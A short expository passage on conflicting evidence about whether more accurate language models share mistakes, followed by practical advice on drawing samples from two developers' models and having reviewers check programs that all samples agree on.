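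The evidence conflicts on whether better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, perhaps because their stronger models avoided the simple errors that the weaker ones shared. However, they did not test the largest models available.

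A team that already draws ten samples can sensibly take five of them from another developer's model of similar strength. This catches some of the errors that a single model repeats, without adding samples. It will not reliably catch errors that arise when most models misread the task description, so a reviewer should still check some of the unanimous programs. The team can use the labels from those reviews to estimate how often unanimous programs are wrong.
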